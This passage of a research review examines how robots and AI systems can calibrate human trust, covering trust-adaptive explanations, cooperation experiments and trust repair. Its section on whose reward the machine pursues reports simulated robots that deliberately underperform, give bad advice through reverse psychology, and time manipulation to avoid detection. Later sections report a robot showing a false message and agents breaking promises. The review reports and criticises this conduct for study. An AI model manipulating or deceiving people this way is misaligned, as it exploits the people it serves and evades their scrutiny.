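Someone who rated their trust at 5 would be expected to rate their reliance at about 6.4, and someone with a trust rating of 9 at about 8.9. Reported reliance rose with trust, but by less than one point for each point of trust. The fitted line gives a reliance rating of 3.27 at zero trust, which Mangalindan and colleagues take to mean that people may still rely on a robot they don't trust. That is plausible, but nobody rated their trust below 3, so the line is a guess in that range, and both ratings are self-reports.

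The model estimated trust only from behaviour, and its estimates tended to be higher when people reported more trust. Akash and colleagues' model lacked this check. But the study didn't test calibration, which it could have done, for example, by asking supervisors how often they expected the robot to succeed with hard objects.

### Warning people who rely on it too much

A machine can respond to misplaced trust without a POMDP. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants flew a simulated drone over roads and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they chose whether to inspect the image themselves or use the drone's automatic inspection, which was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather but only 50 per cent after a thunderstorm began. During the storm, participants were right about 86 per cent of the time when they inspected the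 images themselves.

The software treated someone as trusting the drone too much if they chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was better, and had made the same choice at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. When this happened, one group saw a red warning sign, one heard a falling tone, one saw cartoon eyes on the drone, and one read the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A control group got no cue. All five groups could see an indicator of the drone's current reliability throughout.

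| During the storm | No cue | Written message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of inspections done manually | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The written message significantly improved sensitivity, which measures how well people and the drone together distinguished potholes from undamaged road (zero means not at all). Accuracy was highest with the message but did not differ significantly among the five groups. People without a cue barely changed their behaviour when the storm began, even though the displayed reliability dropped. Constantly displaying reliability may not be enough if people have stopped paying attention to it.

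*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* summarises this experiment as showing that adaptive cues improved trust and team performance. However, the evidence on performance is mixed, and Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from people's choices instead of asking them about it. The message also told people fairly directly that they were making a bad choice, so they may have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone. An experimenter could test this by stopping the messages while the storm continued and seeing whether people went back to automatic inspection.

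The software also depended on the fact that people were better than the drone during the storm, which the experimenters could build in because they controlled the simulated weather. A real drone would have to estimate both its own accuracy and the operator's, and a wrong estimate could lead it to warn people against a good choice. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* also describes a later method, Pred-RC, which predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without information about the machine's confidence. It uses those predictions to decide whether to show the information.

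### Explanations that depend on trust

More recent research applies the same idea to AI assistants. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people answer science questions and doctors diagnose cases from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

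People's trust ratings predicted what they did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor had initially disagreed with the AI.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. For example, it might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis but mention another possible cause of the symptoms. Both kinds of explanation improved decisions when shown at those trust levels. Showing explanations every time helped less and sometimes made decisions worse, perhaps because people saw more misleading explanations or stopped reading them carefully.

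Most of these experiments used a simulated AI so the researchers could control its accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the idea with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions, with 30 people in each group. The figures again cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| Language model | Not adaptive | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
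| Correct advice rejected when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These results show better performance and more appropriate reliance, but not whether people's trust ratings became a better match for the AI's accuracy. The comparison also has a weakness. Explanations can change people's trust, so the people with low trust in the adaptive group may have differed from those with low trust in the other group, even though the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

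The researchers also tried slowing people down. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced their overreliance, but showing people with low trust the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice didn't help. This fits Park's earlier evidence that waiting helps mainly when people can use the time to check something. People also had to wait 15 seconds after the supporting explanations appeared before they could answer, so some of the benefit of those explanations could have come from the wait.

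A high trust rating can be justified. In these experiments, the calibrated version of the simulated AI was right 71 per cent of the time, while people working alone got 67 per cent of the science questions right and doctors got 74 per cent of the diagnoses right. A much more accurate assistant would often deserve a rating of 9, and casting doubt on its answers could do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the assistant's ability instead of reacting to every high or low rating.

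An assistant outside the laboratory would also have to work without a trust rating after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five simple ways of estimating trust, most based on the AI's accuracy so far. The best correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings in new sessions, and none was good at detecting very low or very high trust. So they have good evidence that an assistant can use information about trust, but they don't yet have a practical way to get it.

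### Whose reward does the machine pursue?

A machine that can predict how its behaviour affects trust can also exploit that trust. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, give an example in which a person and a robot are setting a table. They share the goal of getting more plates on the table, but each does better if the other carries them. The robot could easily bring two plates at a time, but it brings only one. A trusting person, unlike a more suspicious one, concludes that carrying plates must be hard for the robot and fetches two more. In one version of their calculation, the robot gains 0.4 points compared with doing all the carrying itself, while the person loses 2.

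Losey and Sadigh also tested a milder form of this with ten volunteers, who helped a robot keep a simulated pendulum upright. The robot's reward included getting people more involved, so it sometimes unbalanced the pendulum on purpose. People did become more involved, but the pendulum spent less time upright. Participants wrongly concluded that the robot wasn't trying to keep it upright, yet their reported understanding of the robot wasn't significantly lower. Losey and Sadigh point out that this could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients may do too little if the robot does too much. But patients might reasonably want to know that the robot is making mistakes to get them more involved.

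The problem can arise even when the person and the robot have the same goal. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot had a 90 per cent chance of dropping the wine glass. It first reached for the can to gauge the person's trust. If the person let it continue, it then dropped plastic bottles on purpose, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. This policy scored higher on average (−1.36) than one designed to maximise trust (−1.65). The result is a good argument against maximising trust, but the policy only partly succeeds at calibration, because the person ends up with a more accurate view of how the robot handles glasses and a less accurate one of how it handles bottles. A robot that could speak or display text could instead tell the person that it often drops glasses.

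Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advised a person whether to wear protective gear. If the robot assumed that people with low trust would do the opposite of what it recommended, it deliberately gave them bad advice. It also tried to lower their trust further, because a person who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as one who reliably obeys. If the robot assumed that people with low trust would ignore it and use their own judgement, it didn't manipulate them. The simulation doesn't show how often real people do the opposite of what a robot advises. Designers have tried to prevent this kind of manipulation by changing the robot's reward.

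Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus for actions that gained trust, with the largest bonus early in the mission. This mostly stopped the manipulation, with almost no loss in mission score when trust started high. When trust started low and people did the opposite of what the robot recommended, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 with the more accurate robot, but lowered the mission score from −768 to −833. The robot also went back to manipulating people at the last site, where there were no future interactions for a loss of trust to affect.

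Rewarding a machine for keeping a person's trust may teach it to avoid getting caught manipulating them. *ToP-ToM (2023)* describes a card game in which a robot has a human partner and another player may cheat. If the robot uses reverse psychology on its partner while the other player is cheating, the partner may find out from the cards and lose trust in the robot. A strategy that put the team's winnings first used reverse psychology 3,484 times when the other player cheated and 454 times when they didn't. The strategy that *ToP-ToM* recommends protected trust mainly by manipulating the partner when they were less likely to find out. It used reverse psychology 192 times when the other player cheated and 1,468 times when they didn't.

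Srinivasan and Thomason suggest telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust, and they oppose using this information to misrepresent what the AI believes. Disclosure would at least let people object, though it may not help them recognise manipulation when it happens. Designers can also restrict what the machine can do. Akash and colleagues' system could decide how much evidence to show, but it couldn't change the robot's recommendation in order to influence trust. That seems a stronger safeguard than rewarding the machine for trust, because the machine can't lie, however much reward lying would earn.

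Even then, a machine could mislead people by choosing which true information to show. For example, an assistant might offer reasons for doubt only when this would benefit its owner, without ever saying anything false. It is also easy to neglect honesty in small details. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants saw a message that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning.

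## Does a cooperative machine get more cooperation from people?

A machine can encourage people to work with it by being a considerate partner, without estimating how much they trust it. If Chiou and John Lee's relational argument is right, people should cooperate more in return, and in most experiments they do. But few of these experiments measured self-reported trust in the machine. In a large one that measured how trustworthy the agent seemed, people cooperated less with an agent that always cooperated than with one that sometimes broke its promises.

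### Two hospitals with too few nurses

Chiou's 2016 dissertation, *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, describes a microworld in which a person and an automated agent each ran a hospital with six treatment rooms, three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon for one minute. Three nurses could cover only three rooms, so using all six required nurses from the other hospital. Each waiting room held six patients, and the hospital turned away any others.

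Each trial lasted eight minutes. Patients arrived at the participant's hospital quickly in one part of the trial and slowly in another, and the agent's hospital had the opposite pattern, so it made sense for the quieter hospital to lend staff to the busier one. But lending a nurse was risky, because more patients might arrive and the agent might not send the nurse back. Chiou told participants only to "treat as many patients as possible", and after each trial they saw a graph of the patients treated in both hospitals.

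Chiou compared a more cooperative agent with a less cooperative one. When a participant asked for staff, the more cooperative agent agreed 100 per cent of the time if it had one or two patients waiting, 75 per cent if it had three or four, and 50 per cent if it had five or six. The less cooperative agent agreed 50, 25 and 0 per cent of the time under the same conditions. The more cooperative agent also checked that the participant had the right person available before asking for staff, while the other agent asked whenever it was short of staff. Each request covered the participant's controls until they answered it, so the less cooperative agent was also more disruptive.

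### When each side has to ask

In Part 1, staff could move only if one scheduler asked and the other agreed, which social psychologists call negotiated exchange. In Experiment 1, 36 people had a quiet period followed by a busy one, and another 36 had the reverse order in Experiment 2. Everyone worked with each agent for two trials, and half started with the less cooperative one. Chiou and John Lee published this part separately as *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience*.

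People lent more staff to the more cooperative agent in both experiments. In Experiment 1, they accepted about 36 per cent of its requests for available staff, compared with 23 per cent of the other agent's. The more cooperative agent accepted 54 per cent of participants' requests, and the other accepted 28 per cent. So people were less generous than the more cooperative agent, but they didn't exploit it by borrowing heavily and refusing to lend. The two hospitals treated more patients in total when the agent was more cooperative, although the difference was small. A nurse the participant couldn't borrow was usually still treating patients at the agent's hospital.

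In Experiment 2, having to ask for help was a problem for people who started with the busy period. They concentrated on their own patients and put off asking, so their requests peaked only towards the end of that period. By then they had a backlog, and they were still using the borrowed staff when the agent's hospital became busy. They remained willing to lend when the agent asked, so being busy seems mainly to have delayed their own requests.

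The less cooperative agent in these experiments refused more requests and also interrupted more often, so the experiments can't show which behaviour people were responding to. Someone who has borrowed two extra nurses also has more staff to lend than someone whose requests the agent refused, so people may have lent more to the cooperative agent regardless of what they thought of it. Chiou acknowledges that the experiments don't separate the social effects of the agent's behaviour from the demands of the task.

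### Giving without being asked

Part 2 used reciprocal exchange, in which each side gives without any agreement about what it will get in return. Participants could no longer ask for staff or refuse them, and could only give staff and hope that the agent would do the same. Earlier research had found that this arrangement builds more trust between people than negotiation does, because giving without a guaranteed return shows that the giver is willing to take a risk. Chiou also hoped it would help busy participants, who would no longer have to remember to ask.

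Each of two groups of 25 people worked with one agent for two trials, with the busy period first. Both agents waited until the participant had run out of a kind of staff. The more cooperative agent then sent that kind if it could, while the less cooperative agent sent any spare member of staff at random. As in Part 1, the chance that each agent would give staff depended on how many patients it had waiting, and the percentages were the same.

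This time people gave the two agents about the same number of staff, and the joint scores were also about the same, but the timing differed. During their own busy period, when they most needed their staff, people gave fewer to the more cooperative agent than to the less cooperative one. They gave the more cooperative agent more when its hospital was busiest.

This was partly because many participants assigned a nurse or a doctor to a room before they had everyone they needed to treat the patient. They then appeared to have run out of staff, so the less cooperative agent sent more, often of the wrong kind, and participants sent many of them back. Chiou's measure of reciprocity counts these returns as generosity. It compares the number of staff a person gave with the number they received, so zero means they gave as many as they received.

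| Staff given, compared with staff received | More cooperative agent | Less cooperative agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part 1, quiet period first | −19% | +10% |
| Part 1, busy period first | +36% | +38% |
| Part 2, busy period first | +5 to 6% | +13 to 18% |

On this measure, people seem at least as generous to the less cooperative agent in every experiment, but a higher score does not mean that they were more helpful in either part. In Part 1, the scores differ partly because the less cooperative agent gave less. Someone who received ten staff and gave eight would score −20 per cent, while someone who received three and gave four would score +33 per cent, despite giving half as many. In Part 2, the agents gave similar numbers, and much of the difference is probably due to participants sending back staff they did not want.

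Chiou also found that the hospitals together treated more patients with reciprocal exchange (an average of 36.0) than with negotiated exchange (32.6) under the same pattern of demand. Chiou, Lee and Su later published work on this comparison in a journal article, *Negotiated and reciprocal exchange structures in human-agent cooperation* (2019).

An increase of more than three patients is substantial, but the arrangement may not have caused all of it. Between Parts 1 and 2, Chiou redesigned the interface and halved the agent's delays, from eight seconds to four when assigning patients or staff and from two seconds to one when collecting staff. A faster agent could treat more patients even if nobody shared anything. Chiou also excluded and replaced two people in Part 2 who never gave the agent any staff, which removed the least cooperative participants. By Chiou's calculation, two fast and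 lucky schedulers could treat 37 patients without sharing, so an average of 36 isn't clear evidence that sharing helped.

The timing of people's gifts is better evidence for reciprocal exchange. They gave staff to the agent during its busy period without prompting, whereas in Part 1 they had waited too long to ask for help themselves. However, one participant called it "a burden needing to deal with someone else" without being able to talk to them. Chiou suggests that a system allowing both requests and unprompted gifts might work better than either alone.

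Participants also didn't seem to notice how considerate the more cooperative agent was. Much of its consideration consisted of *not* doing things, such as not sending a surgeon to someone who needed a nurse. This is a problem for responsivity in general, because people may give a machine no credit for not bothering them.

### Did people trust the agent?

Chiou didn't measure trust in the agent in either part. Before Part 2, participants completed a 20-statement questionnaire about their general tendency to trust, with statements such as "I believe that people are basically moral". They averaged 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 6, and their scores did not significantly predict how they behaved. After Part 2, they answered questions about how much the two hospitals depended on each other.

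Chiou describes sharing staff as a demonstration of trust, because the sharer might not get them back. Some economists use "trust" in a similar way. But sharing is a behaviour, and people can have other reasons for it. A participant with an idle surgeon might send the surgeon next door to raise the joint score, without expecting anything from the agent. These experiments are therefore evidence about cooperation, not trust. A single question about trust after each trial would have helped to connect the two.

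The closest thing to evidence about trust comes from the interviews after Part 2, in which about 13 people mentioned how capable the agent was. One of them put their own patients first even when the agent's waiting room was full or nearly full, because they worried that the agent wouldn't use extra staff correctly. Chiou designed the experiment to look beyond competence, but at least some participants seem to have considered it when deciding whether to cooperate.

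*Reciprocity and Its Neurological Correlates in Human-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Dong and colleagues, including Chiou, 2020) also used a hospital microworld, with 30 people in China. Participants again shared more staff with a more cooperative agent and performed better with it. This suggests that the basic result isn't limited to American students.

Li and colleagues also measured activity in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, by shining near-infrared light through the scalp to track changes in blood oxygen. They found high activation in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when people worked with the more cooperative agent. This area is involved in many kinds of deliberate thinking, so the finding doesn't show that people trusted the agent. They might have been working harder to coordinate with it. Li and colleagues suggest, based on activity elsewhere in the prefrontal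 cortex, that cooperating can be unnecessarily tiring in some situations.

### Agents that break their promises

People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people, a tendency researchers call the machine penalty. For example, human drivers are more likely to deny the right of way at a junction to an autonomous car than to another human driver. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether agents built on the language model GPT-4 could avoid this penalty. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans in advance, and ran it with 1,152 students in China.

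The students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the earlier example of the person and robot who share a loading bay. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 80 and the other earned 10. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other. They often agreed to cooperate, but nothing forced them to keep the agreement. Players had a new partner every round, so they couldn't reward or punish each other later.

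Some students played with humans and others with one of three kinds of agent. The agents' prompts were identical except for a short description of their character. The cooperative agent was instructed to maximise both players' points, the selfish agent to maximise only its own, and the fair agent to put its own interests first but also value fairness and the other player's interests. Wang and colleagues told half the students whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and told the other half only that their partners might be either. The pattern of results was much the same in both groups, and the figures below are for the students who knew.

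The cooperative agent always kept its promises, the fair agent occasionally broke them, and the selfish agent often did. People cooperated about as much with the fair agent as with a human partner (0.11 standard deviations less, which was not a statistically significant difference). They cooperated much less with the cooperative agent (0.52 standard deviations below the level with humans) and least with the selfish one (0.97 below).

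Understandably, people defected against the selfish agent, since cooperating with a defector cost them 30 points. Many also defected against the cooperative agent, though this gained them only 10 points, worth 0.6 yuan. People's guesses about how often other participants had cooperated with this agent were sharply divided, perhaps because some thought its cooperation should be returned and others thought it could be exploited.

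People rated both the fair agent and the cooperative agent as more trustworthy than human partners. The difference was very large for the fair agent, at 1.16 standard deviations. Perceived trustworthiness predicted whether people cooperated with human partners, but it did not significantly predict whether they cooperated with an agent. The best predictor of cooperation with an agent was people's beliefs about how often other people cooperated, followed by how intelligent the agent seemed.

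This is understandable because players earn more by defecting, even when their partner is certain to cooperate. Trusting a partner removes the fear of being cheated, but it also makes cheating safer. A designer who measured trust in the cooperative agent by how much people cooperated with it would probably underestimate that trust.

Wang and colleagues think the fair agent succeeded because it behaved as people often do, cooperating willingly but withdrawing when it expected no cooperation in return. Experts who read the agent's reasoning found that it broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. Across all the agents, people cooperated most when an agent occasionally broke its promises.

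Breaking promises may not have caused people to cooperate. The agents' characters affected their messages as well as their choices, and the fair agent reached agreements with people more often than the others did. Its messages might have persuaded people to cooperate despite its broken promises. A direct test would keep the cooperative agent's messages the same and make it break a few promises at random. Until someone runs that test, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that unconditional cooperation works best, but it doesn't justify building machines that break promises.

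Playing with a new partner each time also removes one of the main benefits of honesty, which is that people will deal with you again. *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value* examined longer-term interactions with people and found that the negotiating agents that repaid favours as promised gained the most for themselves.

Some of people's reluctance to cooperate with machines may depend on the rules of the interaction as well as on the machine itself. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people play a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with partners they assumed to be machines, but the penalty against machines disappeared only when players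 could do both.

### Does strategy matter apart from competence?

In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) tried to vary an agent's strategy separately from its performance in an online search task with 80 people. On each of 63 trials, a person had 20 seconds to move a spotlight over a hidden grid and look for circles with orange centres, while an agent searched the same grid. The person then estimated the total number of these circles and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 9, a direct measure that Chiou did not use.

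The agent reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the circles it had found, a share the researchers called its capability. Its strategy was to sweep the grid row by row, wander at random, or go straight to each target.

People trusted more capable agents more. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest was 0 and their highest was 1. In one group, average trust was 0.18 for the agent that reported the fewest circles, 0.37 for the middle one and 0.53 for the best, and the results in the other group were similar. But capability explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings. Earlier ratings also had an influence, since a model that included people's trust on previous trials made better predictions.

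Dekarske and colleagues left strategy out of their final models because it overlapped too much with capability, which predicted trust fairly well on its own. The overlap may come partly from how they set up the model. If it has a separate term for every capability and every strategy, some terms are redundant, and the usual solution is to drop one of them rather than a whole factor. So the study doesn't show that strategy made no difference. In a 2021 analysis of the same kind of task, Dekarske and Joshi found that people trusted the agent more when its strategy was easier to follow.

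The search strategy also affected how well the agent performed. An agent that goes straight to every target will usually find more of them than one that wanders, even if both report the same percentage of what they find. None of the strategies was more cooperative than the others in Chiou's sense, because the agent never adjusted its search to the person or gave anything up for them.

Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closer to separating cooperation from competence, because all three kinds of agent used the same language model. Participants who knew they were playing with machines thought the fair and selfish agents were about as intelligent as human partners. Participants who didn't know what their partners were gave the fair and cooperative agents good ratings for trustworthiness and the selfish agent worse ones. This suggests that how a machine treats people affects how trustworthy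 it seems, even when its underlying abilities are the same. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the participants who didn't know also tended to rate the selfish agent lower on other qualities, which may have included intelligence.

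## Does trust recover when a machine responds to errors and corrections?

People usually trust a machine less after it makes a mistake, then regain that trust if it goes back to working well. Recovery is less likely if the machine performs badly from the start or keeps failing. Messages from the machine about its mistake have only a small effect on trust on average, although their timing may matter a lot in an emergency. People are also more willing to use a machine's output if they can correct it, even slightly.

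### How much trust does one error cost?

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changes from one trial to the next. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, people saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and people made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

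| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

When people got the answer right both times, bad advice lowered their trust about three times as much as good advice raised it. At that ratio, trust would hold steady only if the aid were right about three-quarters of the time. This rough estimate broadly fits the average trust ratings after the last trial, which were 57 with the 70 per cent aid, 74 with the 80 per cent aid and 82 with the 90 per cent aid. The aid's overall reliability did not significantly affect the size of each change. People ended up trusting a less reliable aid less because it made more mistakes.

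Yang and colleagues see two biases in these changes. The first is outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by its result. People lost more trust when bad advice led them to a wrong final answer (−5.0) than when they ignored it (−3.7). The second is a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid by comparison with themselves. People gained more trust from good advice when their own first answer had been wrong (+1.9) than when it had been right (+1.2). Bad advice also seemed to reduce trust more when people's first answer had been right, but that difference was not quite significant.

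Both patterns could be rational. People who gave up a right answer on the aid's advice had probably trusted it more to begin with, so they had more trust to lose. If someone misjudged a pair of pictures, the pair was probably hard, so it seems reasonable for them to be more impressed by an aid that got it right. One would also expect the contrast effect if responsivity matters, since good advice raised trust most when people needed it.

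### Does trust rise when a machine improves?

If errors reduce trust so much, people may find it hard to regain trust in a machine that starts badly. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 98 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The ratio was always 51 to 49, and each image appeared for only 1.2 seconds. An automated aid recommended an answer before each image. For one group, the aid started at 50 per cent accuracy, the same as chance, and improved in steps until it was always right. For the other group, it started at 100 per cent and declined to 50 per cent.

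Trust started high and then fell among people whose aid got worse. It also fell steadily among people whose aid got better, even as the aid became perfect. Yet this second group's accuracy rose as the aid improved, so they were presumably following at least some of its advice. They seem to have used the aid more while reporting less trust in it.

In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time at first and perfect by the fourth of six blocks. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that automation should be about 70 per cent reliable before people start using it.

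That advice is sensible, but a bad first impression may not fully explain the result. In the first block, people with the 70 per cent aid trusted it less than people with the 50 per cent aid trusted theirs. The 50 per cent aid was no more accurate than a coin toss, and people trusted it too much at first, so part of their later decline in trust may have been a delayed correction. The researchers also recruited the 70 per cent group separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

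Participants may also have failed to notice the improvement, because nobody told them which answers were right. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time without help would disagree with a perfect aid on one trial in five, and might blame the aid. But the same person would disagree with an aid no better than a coin toss half the time, so there was still an improvement to notice. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people's observations of changes in a robot's reliability differ from what the probabilities would predict.

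### A malfunction on the motorway

Trust recovers more easily from a single fault in a machine that otherwise works. In the first of two driving simulator studies by Kraus and colleagues, 31 people played Tetris while an automated car drove along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. Midway through, the car malfunctioned for about half of them. It gave a visual and audible warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The driver then took over until the automation was available again.

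On a seven-point scale, average trust in this group fell from 5.69 to 5.06 after the malfunction. It rose to 5.74 at the next measurement and reached 5.99 by the end of the main drive. The group that had no malfunction finished at 5.72, which was not significantly different.

Trust may have recovered partly because the car warned the driver and stopped safely when it malfunctioned. Trust might take much longer to recover if a car drifted out of its lane without warning. The study couldn't test this, because every malfunction ended in a safe stop.

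Trust also fell when the car prompted the driver to take over at the limit of what it could handle, even though it was working as designed. Trust recovered after the first prompt but not after the second, at the end of the drive. Among people who had experienced no malfunction, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12 and was 5.02 after the automation resumed. Kraus and colleagues measured trust only once more after the second prompt, so it might have recovered later.

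Their second study, with 47 people, tested whether advance information could prevent the drop. Before driving, some people learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. When the car later malfunctioned, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the uninformed drivers and from 5.75 to 5.67 among the informed ones. The information had not significantly lowered people's trust before the malfunction.

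This is encouraging, but only 11 uninformed and 12 informed drivers experienced the malfunction. The drop in trust was statistically significant in only one group, which is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct comparison of the two drops would be. The informed drivers also got practice as well as an explanation. The explanation probably helped limit the drop, though, because everyone in the first study had also experienced a malfunction in practice, without an explanation, and trust still fell when it happened again.

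### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Researchers use the term "trust repair" for a machine's attempts to restore trust after an error, and most of their experiments have tested short messages. *Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an experiment in which 164 people worked with a virtual robot that loaded boxes onto a conveyor belt and sometimes picked the wrong one. The robot then apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box"), denied the mistake, explained that it had the wrong serial number, or promised to do better.

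Experiments on trust repair have produced inconsistent results. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies of robots in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they didn't. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites another review by the same authors, which also found no consistent effects.

Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared trying to repair trust with not trying. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that the overall effect was statistically significant but, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

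Effects can be larger in particular cases even when the average is small, and the kind of failure seems to matter. *Would You Trust Me Now*, a 2025 experiment, distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity, such as deceiving someone. It found that competence failures did more harm to trust in a robot's performance, while integrity failures did more harm to moral trust. After either kind of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. People who were generally more trusting were also more receptive to apologies.

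*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions. The robot's explanation was most effective when the robot blamed external factors and least effective when it admitted a failure of integrity. Effectiveness is therefore a doubtful guide for designers, because a robot that always blamed its surroundings might regain trust with a false explanation.

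Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), a study by Esterwood and Robert found that none of the four messages fully restored trust after three mistakes. Esterwood concludes that a robot should be sure it has mastered a task before it tries to repair trust.

### Should a robot apologise at once?

One set of experiments found a much larger effect than the average, which seemed to depend on timing. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had people follow a robot to a meeting room in an online simulation of an office. The robot either went straight there or took a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and people had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

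In *When Should a Robot Apologize*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after it had guided them to a meeting room. When the robot displayed no message, 71 per cent followed it if it had taken a direct route and 24 per cent if it had taken a detour. In other groups, the robot took the detour and then displayed an apology or a promise, either on reaching the meeting room or during the emergency. Only the messages displayed during the emergency led significantly more people to follow the robot than no message. Nayyar and Wagner summarise the difference as 40 per cent following after an early message and 79 per cent after a late one.

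Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "this time" is more convincing than a promise about "next time", which may never come. The evidence that timing matters is clearer for promises than for apologies, since early and late apologies did not differ significantly.

In another group, the robot also regained people's reliance by displaying "This exit is closer" during the emergency. But the two exits were about equally far away, and participants didn't check. So the experiment shows that a well-timed message can change what people do, but not that they were right to follow the robot.

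Nayyar and Wagner repeated the experiment and varied several details.

| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
| --- | --- |
| Early | 23% |
| Early, with a shorter survey before the emergency | 33% |
| Late | 70% |
| Late, with a shorter survey before the emergency | 58% |
| Late, shown for only five seconds | 68% |
| Late, shown for only three seconds | 53% |
| Early, no emergency | 42% |
| Late, no emergency | 50% |

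The researchers think memories of the mistake and the apology both fade, because shortening the survey narrowed the difference between the effects of early and late messages. But neither of the changes supporting this explanation was statistically significant. Timing also made no significant difference without an emergency, so the finding about timing may not apply to ordinary work.

Nayyar and Wagner may have exaggerated the effect by excluding 234 of their 558 participants, who couldn't correctly identify the robot's message afterwards. In the main late condition, the message stayed on screen as long as the robot was in view. People who followed the robot probably saw the message for longer and so were more likely to remember it than people who walked away. Excluding those who didn't remember it would then raise the share of followers in the remaining sample. This probably doesn't explain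 the whole effect, because even a three-second late message did significantly better than an early one.

Robinette and colleagues recommend that a robot wait until the next decision before addressing its mistake, which could be dangerous if people need to know sooner. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, concluded that telling people about a failure is important for calibrating trust, regardless of timing. The findings are compatible because the first is about whether people follow the robot again, while the second is about whether they trust it appropriately. A robot could report the fault at once and mention it again when the person next decides whether to rely on it.

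### Changing words or changing behaviour

An apology gives people little evidence that the machine will do better. In the evacuation experiments, people had seen no improvement in the robot's guidance when they decided whether to follow it. The car in Kraus and colleagues' study offered no apology but drove well again, and trust recovered within one or two overtaking manoeuvres. The two settings are too different for a direct comparison, but these results and the small average effect of repair messages suggest that a machine's performance after an error usually affects trust more than its messages do.

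*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's apologies largely restored people's ratings of its communication but only partly restored their ratings of its competence. The paper recommends combining expressions of regret with corrective action. For tasks where the robot gives information, it suggests that the robot also show evidence people can check, such as a photo of the workspace.

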